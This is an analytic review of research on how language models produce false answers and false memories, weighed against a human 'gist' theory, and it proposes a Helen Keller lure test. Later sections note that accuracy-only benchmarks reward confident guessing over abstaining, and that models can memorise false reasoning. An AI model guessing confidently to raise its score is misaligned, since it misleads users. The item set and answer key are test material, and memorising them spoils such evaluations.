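*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" differently, to mean the misuse of accurate memories in a new situation. In one test, a model's memory held six film reviews, with a "[!]" tag on all the positive ones. The model made the error if it then called a tagged negative review positive because of the tag. The examples stayed in the prompt word for word, so no detail was missing. In a similar test with maths problems, storing more examples made the errors more common. Preserving raw records would not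 prevent this kind of false memory, and these errors provide no evidence about gist.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would give the same conversations to three versions of one agent. One would keep the full transcript, one only a summary, and one both. The tester would then ask each version about facts from the conversations, lures and unrelated controls. If the gist account is right, the summary-only version should accept many more lures but few extra controls, and the version with both should do better as long as its search finds the right part of the transcript. Zou's test of Claude Opus 5.5 used part of this design, since the model answered from its own notes. It accepted no lures, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the notes contained the original words.

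The tester should also read the summaries, because they may already contain the lure. Suppose a user mentions taking metformin and cutting down on sugar but never mentions diabetes. The model might write "user has diabetes" in its summary, although doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. The agent could then read the summary correctly and still say that the user mentioned having diabetes. A better search or a stricter threshold would not remove this false memory, because it arose when the model wrote the summary.

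## Whether errors about facts learned in training follow gist

The four predictions of the gist account are harder to test on facts learned in training than on a word list in the prompt. With a word list, the tester knows exactly what the model had to remember. Nobody has such a list for trained knowledge, since models learn from trillions of tokens and most companies keep their training text secret. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as why models invent facts or how many facts they store.

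### Wrong answers usually have the right type

If gist shapes a model's errors, its wrong answers should resemble the right ones, and in a loose sense they do. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared newspapers' mistakes with those of language models. Among 245 false answers to knowledge questions in JTruthfulQA, a Japanese test, they found "numerous" cases, though they give no count, where a model had swapped a name for another of the same type, such as confusing Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister of Japan. They also examined 375 wrong answers to number questions in another collection, HaluEval, and most had as many digits as the correct answer. This is weaker evidence because HaluEval's makers deliberately induced the false answers.

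Journalists at the newspaper Nikkei also confused names, but about a fifth of its 234 corrections fixed a wrong unit, a wrong order of magnitude (2 tons for 20,000 tons) or a character that sounds like the right one. Only one of the 620 model errors was of these kinds, and the models mostly gave wrong answers of a sensible type.

*FactNet* (2026), which describes a large multilingual database of facts, tested models on 2,000 facts and sorted their wrong answers by type. In 34% of the wrong answers, the model confused related things with similar names. In 28% it substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and in 24% it gave a wrong number in the correct units. These shares partly reflect the questions, a quarter of which were about time and a quarter about quantities. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) marks the exact wrong words in 1,789 false answers in Arabic. About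 78% of the answers contained only one marked error, often in an otherwise plausible reply.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, studied how models arrive at an answer of the right type. They put an irrelevant sentence before a factual question and checked whether the answer changed. In their main example, a model asked for the original language of *A Secret* answered French, but it answered Japanese when the question followed a sentence about Honda making the Honda Civic.

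The researchers ran 106 million such combinations. The irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed 38.3% of its answers. The researchers then annotated 500 candidate answers that the added sentence had made much more likely. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the class the question called for, 81.6% drew on something in the irrelevant sentence, and 71.0% did both. If the two properties were independent, about 69% of the answers would have had both, so the 71.0% adds little information beyond the two separate figures.

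Cheng and colleagues also worked out which word each layer of the model favoured, and found that the general class came before the specific answer. In one example the leading word was "languages" at layer 16, "English" by layer 24 and "Japanese" at the end. When they blocked attention to the irrelevant sentence in two layers, 465 of 1,000 answers that had followed that sentence changed to answers based on the question. Llama 3 70B was affected about as often as the 8B model.

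The question about *A Secret* contains the words "original language", so even someone who had never heard of the work would name a language. A model that settles on "a language" before choosing which one looks like a person who has the gist but not the detail, but the class comes from the question. The 84.4% therefore shows that the models gave the kind of answer the question called for, not that they remembered anything about the work.

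Kalai and colleagues describe wrong dates that a model gave for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. A wrong date has the right form, a day and a month, but it doesn't follow from any gist. Bed, rest and tired all suggest "sleep", but being a computer scientist doesn't make 3 March a better guess than 9 October.

A mathematical argument also suggests that such errors can occur without gist. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a system with limited memory that must pick out the facts from many plausible statements. If the facts are few and scattered at random among the statements, the system will tend to accept many false ones. These facts share no theme, so limited memory is enough to produce the errors.

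Wrong answers are evidence of gist only if they are closer to the truth than the question requires. For example, about a quarter of all dates fall in autumn. If a model gave wrong birthdays for people born in autumn, but much more than a quarter of those wrong dates were in autumn, and it did not favor autumn dates for people born in spring, it would have retained the season but not the day. The error counts above do not include this comparison.

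### Stronger facts displace weaker ones

A model may also get a fact wrong because it has learned a similar one better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied rewritten lessons, named this effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one of their examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". In another, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. This looks very much like a lure error, since Kaplan fits the question's theme so well.

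To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on two groups of statements that shared most of their words. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" illustrate the idea. A model that has seen the first far more often may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Their score is a ratio:

*R* = (share of weaker-group prompts that get the stronger group's answer) / (share of stronger-group prompts answered correctly).

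They varied three things, one at a time:

- Relative popularity, *P*, is the number of statements in the stronger group divided by the number in the weaker one. It ran from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, *L*, is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens by their count and only "singer" is distinctive, so *L* is 7. It ran from 1 to 100.
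- Model size, *S*, ran from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

In each case, the error score rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c), *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*_c), *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*_c),

where the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Going from a popularity ratio of 2 to 10 therefore adds as much error as going from 10 to 50. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 100%.

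Zhang and colleagues then used these curves to predict the errors of existing models after further training on invented facts. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, equivalent to predicting 54% when the rate was 50%.

The effect of model size is a problem for the gist account, because larger models tend to retain more exact detail, which should protect them from lures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb weaker statements into stronger ones. A gist theorist could reply that larger models also have stronger gist, much as sleep may strengthen both exact and gist memory in people.

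But the researchers built the training statements in this experiment from tokens sampled from the model's vocabulary, so the statements overlapped in wording and had no common gist. Overshadowing seems to need only shared wording and more training on some statements than on others. It also differs from the DRM effect because the model did learn the wrong answer, as the answer to something else.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account that treats overshadowing as a special case. They look for triggers in the prompt. A trigger is a set of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. The association between a trigger *s* and an answer *o* is

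Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [*P*(*o* appears, given that *s* appears) / *P*(*o* appears)].

Suppose "Elton John" turns up in 1% of a model's outputs overall and in 8% when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, for which he wrote songs. Then Ψ is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1.

If the triggers act independently, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its associations with all the triggers in the prompt, plus a term for how common the answer is overall. A wrong answer is more likely than the right one when its total is higher. For example, OLMo-7B has to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, given that the name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model answers Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes that answer even more likely, although the sentence is no evidence for it.

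This is close to the activation account of human false memory, in which each list word adds activation to "sleep". It also suggests that the model should repeat the same wrong answer with confidence when that answer's trigger is much stronger than the right one's. If the associations are about equal, or all weak because the fact is very rare, the answer depends on random sampling and may change between attempts.

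In both accounts, errors depend only partly on how often a fact appears in training. When Zhang and colleagues increased the relative length while holding the popularity ratio constant, errors still rose. They also argue that a model can get a fact wrong even when the fact is not rare, as long as a competing one is more dominant. In Sun and colleagues' formula, the overall frequency of an answer is one of several terms. Still, both accounts can explain the errors using only counts of which tokens occur together, without assuming that the model stores a theme.

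### Do more related facts cause more errors?

The gist account predicts more lure errors on topics where a model has learned many related facts. Barman and colleagues tested something close to this with Qwen2.5-7B and PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?" They counted each question's neighbours, meaning the sentences in a sample of Wikipedia whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the question's embedding.

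| Neighbours | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50–200 | 25.7% |
| 200–500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

They also had a group with 500 to 1,000 neighbours but don't give its accuracy in the text. They conclude that similar facts interfere with one another in the model's weights.

The fall from 100% to 11% probably exaggerates the effect. Barman and colleagues do not report how many questions each group contained, and a model of this size is unlikely to answer a large group of PopQA questions perfectly, so the first group may have held only a handful. If the true accuracy there were also 25.7%, the model would answer both questions in a group of two correctly about 7% of the time by chance. Without the first group, accuracy falls from 26% to 11%, which is still a large difference. The curve they fitted to the results explains only half of the variation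 (*R*² = 0.501).

The number of neighbours is also a doubtful measure of how many related facts the model learned, because the Wikipedia sample had only 20,000 sentences, a tiny fraction of the model's training text. The similarity threshold of 0.4 looks loose too. With the same embedding model, Barman and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.864 to exclude every unrelated word in their DRM test, although similarities between whole sentences may be lower.

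Popularity could distort the result in either direction. Famous people appear in more sentences, so questions about them may have more neighbours but also be easier. But a plainly worded question about an obscure person could resemble many sentences about other people. Because the questions follow templates, the neighbour count may largely reflect whether a question is about an occupation, a capital or a film director. Barman and colleagues did not control for popularity or question type. The data would have allowed it, since *ballast evalsets*, a public collection that includes PopQA questions, lists a popularity count next to each subject. A reanalysis could compare questions of the same type about equally popular people.

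Accuracy alone also cannot show which wrong answers the model gave. This matters because, in the test with object–location pairs, Cao and colleagues found that more facts per item made GPT-4.1 accept more recombined foils without making it worse at recognising true pairs. Barman and colleagues report a 69% rate of Qwen answers that were in the right category but wrong in detail, but they don't break this figure down by number of neighbours, so it cannot show whether the model makes more lure errors on crowded topics.

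A better-controlled experiment separates the number of new facts from how much they resemble old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on between a thousand and a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had already learned by 39 percentage points. With random codes, the loss was between 0 and 4 points, however many facts they added.

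The number of new facts alone therefore did little damage, and new facts interfered with old ones mainly when the names looked alike. That supports the idea that related facts compete, but "Bergadena" resembles Bergamo in spelling rather than meaning. A test of gist would need places that have a lot in common but very different names, such as invented Italian hill towns, and would need to check whether the model's wrong answers fit the theme of the new facts.

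### Details that models store but fail to produce

In fuzzy-trace theory, people accept lures when their exact memory has faded or does not come to mind. A wrong answer from a model could likewise mean that the detail is missing from its weights or that the model did not retrieve it in response to the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

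They gave each model the passage that leads up to a fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of its gradable attempts. To count the fact as known, they required the model to pass four ordinary questions without the passage, two asking for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse. For example, one fact in their paper is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig there.

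GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26–34% of them. They still could not recall 11–12% even when they could write out their thinking before answering. In Gemma 3, an open model, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion one, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

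Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, which is close to the reported pattern. Real failures are not independent, though, and a gap remains under a fairer comparison. On questions in the original direction, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Rarity also reduced recall much more than encoding. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between the most and least popular subjects was 5 points for encoding and 21 points for recall.

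Recognition was easier than recall for reversed questions. GPT-5's recall rate fell from 82.9% to 74% when questions were reversed, but on multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. The wrong options matched the right answer in type and theme, which made them similar to lures. Because they also fit the gist, a model must know more than the gist to pick the right answer.

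In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result for overshadowed facts without further training. Their method finds the part of the prompt to which the model gives too little weight and increases that weight. On one set of questions about time, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41% to 65%. In both cases, the models must have contained at least some of the information they did not use at first.

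These findings fit the part of fuzzy-trace theory that concerns exact memories failing to come to mind, but they do not show that models then answer from gist. Calderon and colleagues counted how often models failed, but not whether the wrong answers stayed close to the theme. A model that cannot recall where Oasis first played might name another Manchester venue, which would suggest gist, or simply a famous concert hall.

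The theory is also hard to apply to weights. It supposes that people store gist and verbatim traces separately, but Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found little sign of such a division in language models. They inserted new passages into the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and checked how many words the models could later repeat exactly. The models memorised passages only after those passages had appeared repeatedly. They generally remembered ordinary text better than the same words in scrambled order, and later, more capable versions remembered more of both.

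Huang and colleagues also found that only some words in a memorised passage depended on the text that triggered it. The model could fill in the rest using its general knowledge of language. Attempts to remove memorised passages often failed and made the model worse at other things. The cleanest test of gist is therefore hard to run on trained knowledge, because it requires deleting the exact record while keeping much of the meaning. This was possible in the experiments with running summaries, but nobody has a reliable way to do it to a model's weights.

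Some false answers may be exact memories of something false. Part of a model's later training uses answers the model generated itself, and an answer can reach the right conclusion through false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that in some models up to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers were false, and that models memorised such falsehoods. Someone who saw only the final error might mistake it for a gist-based guess when the model was repeating what it had learned.

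### Themes that spread from the prompt

Models can also give thematic answers when there is no fact to remember. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The researchers called this semantic leakage, because an irrelevant concept in the prompt influences the model's output.

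The leakage test used 109 prompts that each included a concept, and each model also answered the same prompts without the concept. The leak rate is the share of comparisons in which the answer to the prompt with the concept was closer in meaning to that concept, with ties counting as half. A model with no leakage should score 50%. All 13 models scored higher, from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the similarity measure. Models trained to follow instructions mostly leaked more than the versions without that training.

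A few months later, *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 to see whether small models leak less. On the original prompts, one similarity measure gave leakage scores of 69% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 75% for 1.5 billion, 83% for 3 billion and 75% for 7 billion. The peak at 3 billion is partly an artefact, because that model tended to repeat the concept outright, as in a cake with "tangerine orange" icing and "tangerine orange" candles. The smallest models often continued in the same way whatever the prompt mentioned, so their lower scores may only mean that the prompt had less effect on their output.

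One possible explanation is that models build a consistent picture of a person, and someone who loves koalas might have odd tastes in food. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation with 246 prompts in three versions, or 738 in all. Two versions attached the concept to the person in the question, and the third attached it to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked in the third version, so the concept only has to be present in the prompt. Four of them leaked more in that version than when the concept was attached to the person in the question.

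Chen and colleagues found the same with gender stereotypes. When a story character merely walked past a shop or another place that people associate with one gender, the models' guesses about the character's gender shifted 73% as much as when the character took part.

Leakage shows how easily a theme can steer an answer, but it is not false memory. Nobody knows Michael's favourite food, so the model has no stored fact to get wrong when it answers "eucalyptus leaves". The results suit an association account better than a gist account, since a single word is enough to produce the effect. The leak rate doesn't measure how strong the influence is, because a tiny increase in similarity counts as much as a large one. Cheng and colleagues' Honda example is closer to a lure test, because its question has a correct answer that the irrelevant sentence can displace.

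### A verdict on each prediction

None of these results contradicts the gist account. But the experiments that controlled what the models learned used random tokens and invented place names, so they are better evidence of competition between similar wordings than of the influence of meaning.

1. Lures should attract more errors than unrelated items. This has support in a weak form, since most wrong answers have the right type and some come from better-known facts on the same theme. Whether they are closer to the truth than the question requires is untested.

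2. Lure errors should rise as exact memory weakens while gist survives. This is untested for trained knowledge. Models fail more often on rare facts, but Calderon and colleagues did not measure how much gist the models had kept or how many of the errors were thematic.

3. Lure errors should rise with the number of related items. This has support for statements that share wording, from the overshadowing experiments. For facts that share only meaning it is untested, because the PopQA result leaves too many other explanations open.

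4. Retrieving exact detail should suppress lure errors. This is untested too. Thinking helps models find the right answer, but a model that gives the right answer to an open question cannot also give the lure. A proper test would offer the model a false answer and see whether it rejects it more often once it has recalled the true one.

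## Building lure items for facts learned in training

A DRM test measures memory for a list, whereas a model that invents a book title is answering a question about the world. A 1974 experiment by Sulin and Dooling comes closer to the model's situation. People listened to a passage, and the experimenters told some of them that it was about Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) reports that, in a recognition test a week later, people who connected the passage with Keller showed a strong tendency to accept sentences that had not been in it, such as one stating that the main character was blind.

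Brewer and Nakamura explain this as old knowledge mixing with new. Details of the passage fade first, so memory comes to depend more on what people already knew about Keller. Sulin and Dooling's study is one of several in which the effect grew with time. Dooling's later *Episodic and Semantic Aspects of Memory for Prose* similarly concludes that memory for a text draws less on the original episode and more on general knowledge as time passes.

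This error differs from fabrication, though, because Keller really was blind and these people were wrong only about what the passage had stated. The experiment applies directly to a model with a document in its prompt, since the model might attribute to the document something it learned in training. When a model answers from trained knowledge alone, there is no passage to misremember, so a lure has to be false about the world.

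### The procedure

The seven steps below are a proposal that combines existing methods and has not yet been tested on real models. Šardi and Repovš plan a test with a similar aim, but their outline contains no items or results.

1. Choose a closed set of facts that someone can check, such as the books of one author. With a full bibliography, a tester can show that a title is false, which would be much harder for something like "opinions Keller held". The cost is coverage, because errors about books may reveal little about errors in drug doses. Fame is a trade-off too. Well-known authors have reliable bibliographies, but strong models make few mistakes about them. Keller is convenient for an example, but a working test would need many authors who are less famous.

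2. Find out what the model can state. Ask for the titles and dates in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and ask separately what kind of books the author wrote. A change of angle can bring out more. In experiments by Pichert and Anderson that Brewer and Nakamura describe, people read about a house from the viewpoint of a burglar or a home buyer. When they later switched viewpoints, they recalled details they had left out before. The answers let the tester find authors whose theme the model knows but whose titles it does not, which is where the gist account predicts the most lure errors. But those authors will differ from model to model, so the tester should also report results for the full set.

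3. Write four kinds of false item. A theme-consistent title fits what the author wrote about. An associated but off-theme title belongs to a book with some connection to the author but a different subject. A recombined item joins two true details that do not belong together, and an unrelated item is a real book with no link to the author. It is worth measuring theme and association separately, since Chang and colleagues found that they affect false recognition differently. People who do not know the bibliography can rate how well each title fits the author, and a count of texts that mention both author and title can stand in for association. This takes time, and many candidate items will fail.

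4. Match the items for frequency, length and fluency. Familiarity alone can pass for knowledge. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley had people read names that were not famous and found that the names could later seem famous simply because people had read them before. For fluency, a tester can use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, which de Langis and colleagues compute for answers longer than one token. The sentence used for this should not mention the author. A title about touch becomes more probable after "Helen Keller wrote" because it fits her, and matching on that number would remove the effect the test is looking for. Frequency is harder to match, since exact counts are possible only for models with public training text, such as OLMo.

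5. Ask for both free recall and yes-or-no recognition. Recall is closer to fabrication in ordinary use, but someone has to classify every wrong answer. Recognition makes comparison easy, but it puts the false title into the prompt, where it may influence the answer. The two tests should run in separate conversations. In Chang and colleagues' comparison of human norms, people made fewer recognition errors on lists that were easier to recall (*r* = −.52), but only when they had recalled the lists before the recognition test. Without that earlier recall, there was no reliable correlation. A tester who always asks for recall first could therefore create a link between knowledge and lure errors that would not otherwise be there.

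6. Vary the wording and allow "I don't know". De Langis and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the instructions and varied the punctuation, spacing and capital letters around each item. Some questions should also reverse the answer, as in "Did someone other than Keller write this book?", so that a habit of saying yes does not always produce the same error. The cost is volume. With 100 authors, nine items each and 30 versions of the prompt, one model has to answer 27,000 questions. Abstention also lowers the number of errors without showing that the model knows more, so the tester has to count it separately.

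7. Run the test with and without documents or tools. To test trained knowledge, the tester has to switch off web search. A second run puts the full bibliography in the prompt, and a third gives only a sentence about the author's usual subjects. If lure errors fall with the bibliography and rise with the sentence about subjects, while errors on unrelated items hardly change, the result fits the gist account well. A run with web search is closer to how people use many chatbots, but the search may find the answer, or even the test itself.

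In steps 5 and 6, it also helps to record the probability of "yes" where the service provides it, because a lure can affect the model even when the model rejects it. *Decision latencies to thematic and nonthematic distractors in prose* reports a similar effect in people. Students read metaphorical passages with or without a title that revealed the theme. Knowing the theme made them slower to reject related words, but only for the easier of two passages, and each group had only ten students.

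### A worked set: the books of Helen Keller

The true items are two of Keller's own books. *The Story of My Life* (Keller, 1903), which she wrote at 22, describes her childhood and education. *Teacher* (Keller, 1955) is a tribute to Anne Sullivan Macy, who taught her. One of the lures is a biography, *The Story of Helen Keller* (Hickok, 1958), which retells the same childhood in chapters such as "W-A-T-E-R" and "Everything Has a Name!"

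| Statement | Kind of item | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keller is the author of *The Story of My Life* | True | Published in 1903 |
| Keller is the author of *Teacher* | True | Published in 1955 |
| Keller is the author of *Life at My Fingertips* | Theme-consistent | By Robert Smithdas, who was also deaf and blind |
| Keller is the author of *The Story of Helen Keller* | Theme-consistent and strongly associated | By Lorena Hickok |
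| Keller is the author of *Over the Teacups* | Associated but off-theme | By Oliver Wendell Holmes, who printed a letter from Keller in it |
| *The Story of My Life* first appeared in 1955 | Recombined | 1955 is the date of *Teacher* |
| *Teacher* first appeared in 1903 | Recombined | 1903 is the date of *The Story of My Life* |
| *The Story of My Life* first appeared in 1951 | Control for the dates | The year belongs to neither book |
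| Keller is the author of *The Wonders of the Colorado Desert* | Unrelated | By George Wharton James |

Theme and association are hard to separate even in this small set. *The Miracle Worker*, William Gibson's play about Keller and her teacher, is much more strongly associated with her than *Over the Teacups*, but it also fits the theme. *Over the Teacups* is off-theme, but its link to her may be too weak to affect a model. Smithdas's book is the best of the theme-consistent lures, but writers often compare him with Keller, so it is probably somewhat associated with her too. An invented title would avoid this problem, but a model might reject it only because the title never appeared in its training text.

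The two date swaps are not equally tempting either. People usually write their life story late in life, so 1955, when Keller was in her seventies, might seem a more natural date for *The Story of My Life* than the real one. Lew and Howe found a similar effect with objects and places. People studied objects in odd locations, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. When later shown the pan on the stove, where they would expect it, they were more likely to falsely remember seeing it there. A recombined item that makes more sense than the truth therefore tests expectations as well as the ability to keep details together. Comparing it with the opposite swap gives some idea of how much expectation contributes.

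A set of items about one author cannot show what kind of errors a model tends to make. Across many such sets, the main patterns would mean roughly the following.

| What the model does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accepts theme-consistent titles far more than associated or unrelated ones | It relies on gist, provided that the items match in frequency and fluency |
| Accepts associated titles as often as theme-consistent ones | It relies on links between names, whatever the subject |
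| Accepts swapped dates but rejects the control date and the false titles | It knows the details but not which ones belong together |
| Accepts every kind of false item about equally often | It has a bias towards yes |
| Rejects false and true items alike | It has a bias towards no, or does not know the books |
| Rejects the lures but names one when asked to list Keller's books | It can recognise the error but does not check its own answers |

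The last pattern matters most for fabrication in ordinary use, because users mostly ask open questions. A model that shows this pattern would score well on a test that used only yes-or-no questions.

If a model shows the first pattern, the tester should look at the results from step 2. The gist account predicts that a model will accept more theme-consistent titles for authors whose subjects it has learned but whose titles it cannot list. If it accepts them just as often for authors it has learned nothing about, it is probably accepting them for some other reason, such as that they sound like good book titles.

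### The model may recognise the test

The DRM lists and the papers about them have been public for decades, and Zou found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the missing words of the classic lists. Chang and colleagues have also posted trial-level recognition data for all 55 of their lists, so a model could in principle have learned which lures people accept most often. Keller has a similar problem, because Sulin and Dooling's experiment is well known in psychology.

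Signs of this contamination include a model supplying the lure when given only the other items, mentioning false-memory experiments in its written reasoning, or making fewer errors on published sets than on new ones of similar difficulty. None of these signs is certain to appear, and a model may simply give the answers it has learned.

A test of trained knowledge requires the facts to be in the training data, but the tester needs to keep the particular false items and the answer key private. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a few sample sets, then write new items for each round. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the unpublished items.

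### A "false" item may be true

A tester who makes recombined items by giving Keller's titles to other authors could easily write a true statement by accident. Clarence Darrow, the American lawyer, also wrote an autobiography called *The Story of My Life*, and Sylvia Ashton-Warner, a New Zealand teacher, wrote a book called *Teacher*. Dates that are meant to be false can also be defensible. A magazine serialised *The Story of My Life* in 1902, so 1902 could reasonably be accepted as the year it first appeared. Even an item about *Over the Teacups* needs careful wording, because Keller wrote a few of the words in it.

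Testers can often spot a lure that is actually true because several strong models accept it under nearly every wording, or because a model explains its answer and the explanation turns out to be correct. A fair check covers every lure that a model accepts and a random sample of those it rejects. If the tester checks only the accepted lures, corrections can only lower the model's error count, and a true statement that the model wrongly rejected will still count as a success.

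### A lure may suggest its own answer

*The Story of Helen Keller* is an odd title for a book by Helen Keller, because few people use their full name in the title of an autobiography. A model could therefore reject it without having learned which books she wrote. It could also accept it only because her name appears in both the question and the title.

To detect such clues, the tester can use the same wording with an invented person, for example by asking whether Anna Weller wrote *The Story of Anna Weller*. If the model rejects that title about as often as the original lure, the wording explains the rejections and the tester should discard the item. The tester can also ask people who have never read about the author to guess which titles are false. If the items contain no clues, their guesses should be no better than chance.

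### Refusals can hide errors

Training for safety or style may make a model decline questions, or hedge so much that its answer is neither yes nor no. This lowers the lure rate without making the model better at separating true from false. If the model also declines many of the true items, that is a sign of this problem. Models are more likely to decline or hedge on questions about living people or medicine than on questions about Keller, so a test that mixes subjects should report refusals separately for each subject.

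If a model answers only 20 of 100 lure questions and accepts six of the lures, its error rate is 6% of all questions but 30% of those it answered. The first figure is closer to what a user would experience, and the second shows how often the model is wrong when it does answer. Researchers need both, along with the same two figures for the true items.

The tester can also repeat the test without the "I don't know" option. If a model that often chose that option then accepts many more lures but no more unrelated titles, the option was masking a lure effect.

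### The theme-consistent item may simply be more common

This failure is probably the hardest to rule out, because books on an author's subject also tend to appear in texts about that author. If frequency is the cause, acceptance will rise with frequency for every kind of item, including unrelated items. Matching items on frequency helps, but the match is never exact when the training text is secret.

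A better solution is to ask about each title with two authors. Mary Austin wrote about the deserts of the American Southwest, so *The Wonders of the Colorado Desert* is a theme-consistent lure for her and *Life at My Fingertips* is not. For Keller, *Life at My Fingertips* is the theme-consistent lure. Here are invented results from many repetitions of the four questions.

| False title | Accepted as Keller's | Accepted as Austin's |
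|---|---|---|
| *Life at My Fingertips* | 30% | 6% |
| *The Wonders of the Colorado Desert* | 5% | 28% |

The average acceptance rate is 29% when the title fits the author and 5.5% when it does not, a difference of 23.5 percentage points. Because each title appears once with each author, the difference cannot be explained by a title's overall frequency, length or fluency, or by a general readiness to say yes about one of the authors. If the model accepted *Life at My Fingertips* only because the title was familiar, it would accept it about as often for Austin as for Keller.

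The comparison does not control for association, since a title may still appear more often in texts about the author it fits. The tester therefore needs pairs in which the better-fitting title appears with the author's name no more often than the other title does. Such pairs are scarce for famous authors and easier to find for obscure ones, but obscure authors' bibliographies take longer to check.

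## What current factuality tests measure

In most factuality tests, a model answers short questions and is scored on how many it gets right. The best known is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one short, checkable answer. One question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model usually grades the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

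Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA. They report each model's average score both with no penalty for errors and with one point deducted per error. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers. Replies that are neither correct nor wrong are abstentions.

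| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four models, but when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only about half the time, while the other three nearly always did. The last column matters more than the first for studying fabrication. All four companies have since released stronger models, so these figures are more useful for comparing scoring rules than for choosing a model.

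SimpleQA Verified, a later revision by Google researchers, keeps 1,000 of the questions and removes duplicates and doubtful answers. Neither version can show why a model failed. A model that gets Santa Anna's dates wrong may never have learned them or may have mixed him up with another general, but the score is the same either way. Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test gives more evidence about causes because it has ten questions about each fact, but a full run on one frontier model costs about $500.

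### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers in two parts, the first of which concerns pretraining. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, they prove that a newly pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

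The second part explains why the errors survive later training. Developers select and tune models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. Under plain accuracy, guessing earns *p* on average and abstaining earns nothing, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. If each error costs *L* points, a guess earns

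*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for an error | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence | Guess only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 90% |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. The same arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no lure test. Guessing by coin flip earns half a point per item on average under plain accuracy, and zero if each wrong answer loses a point.

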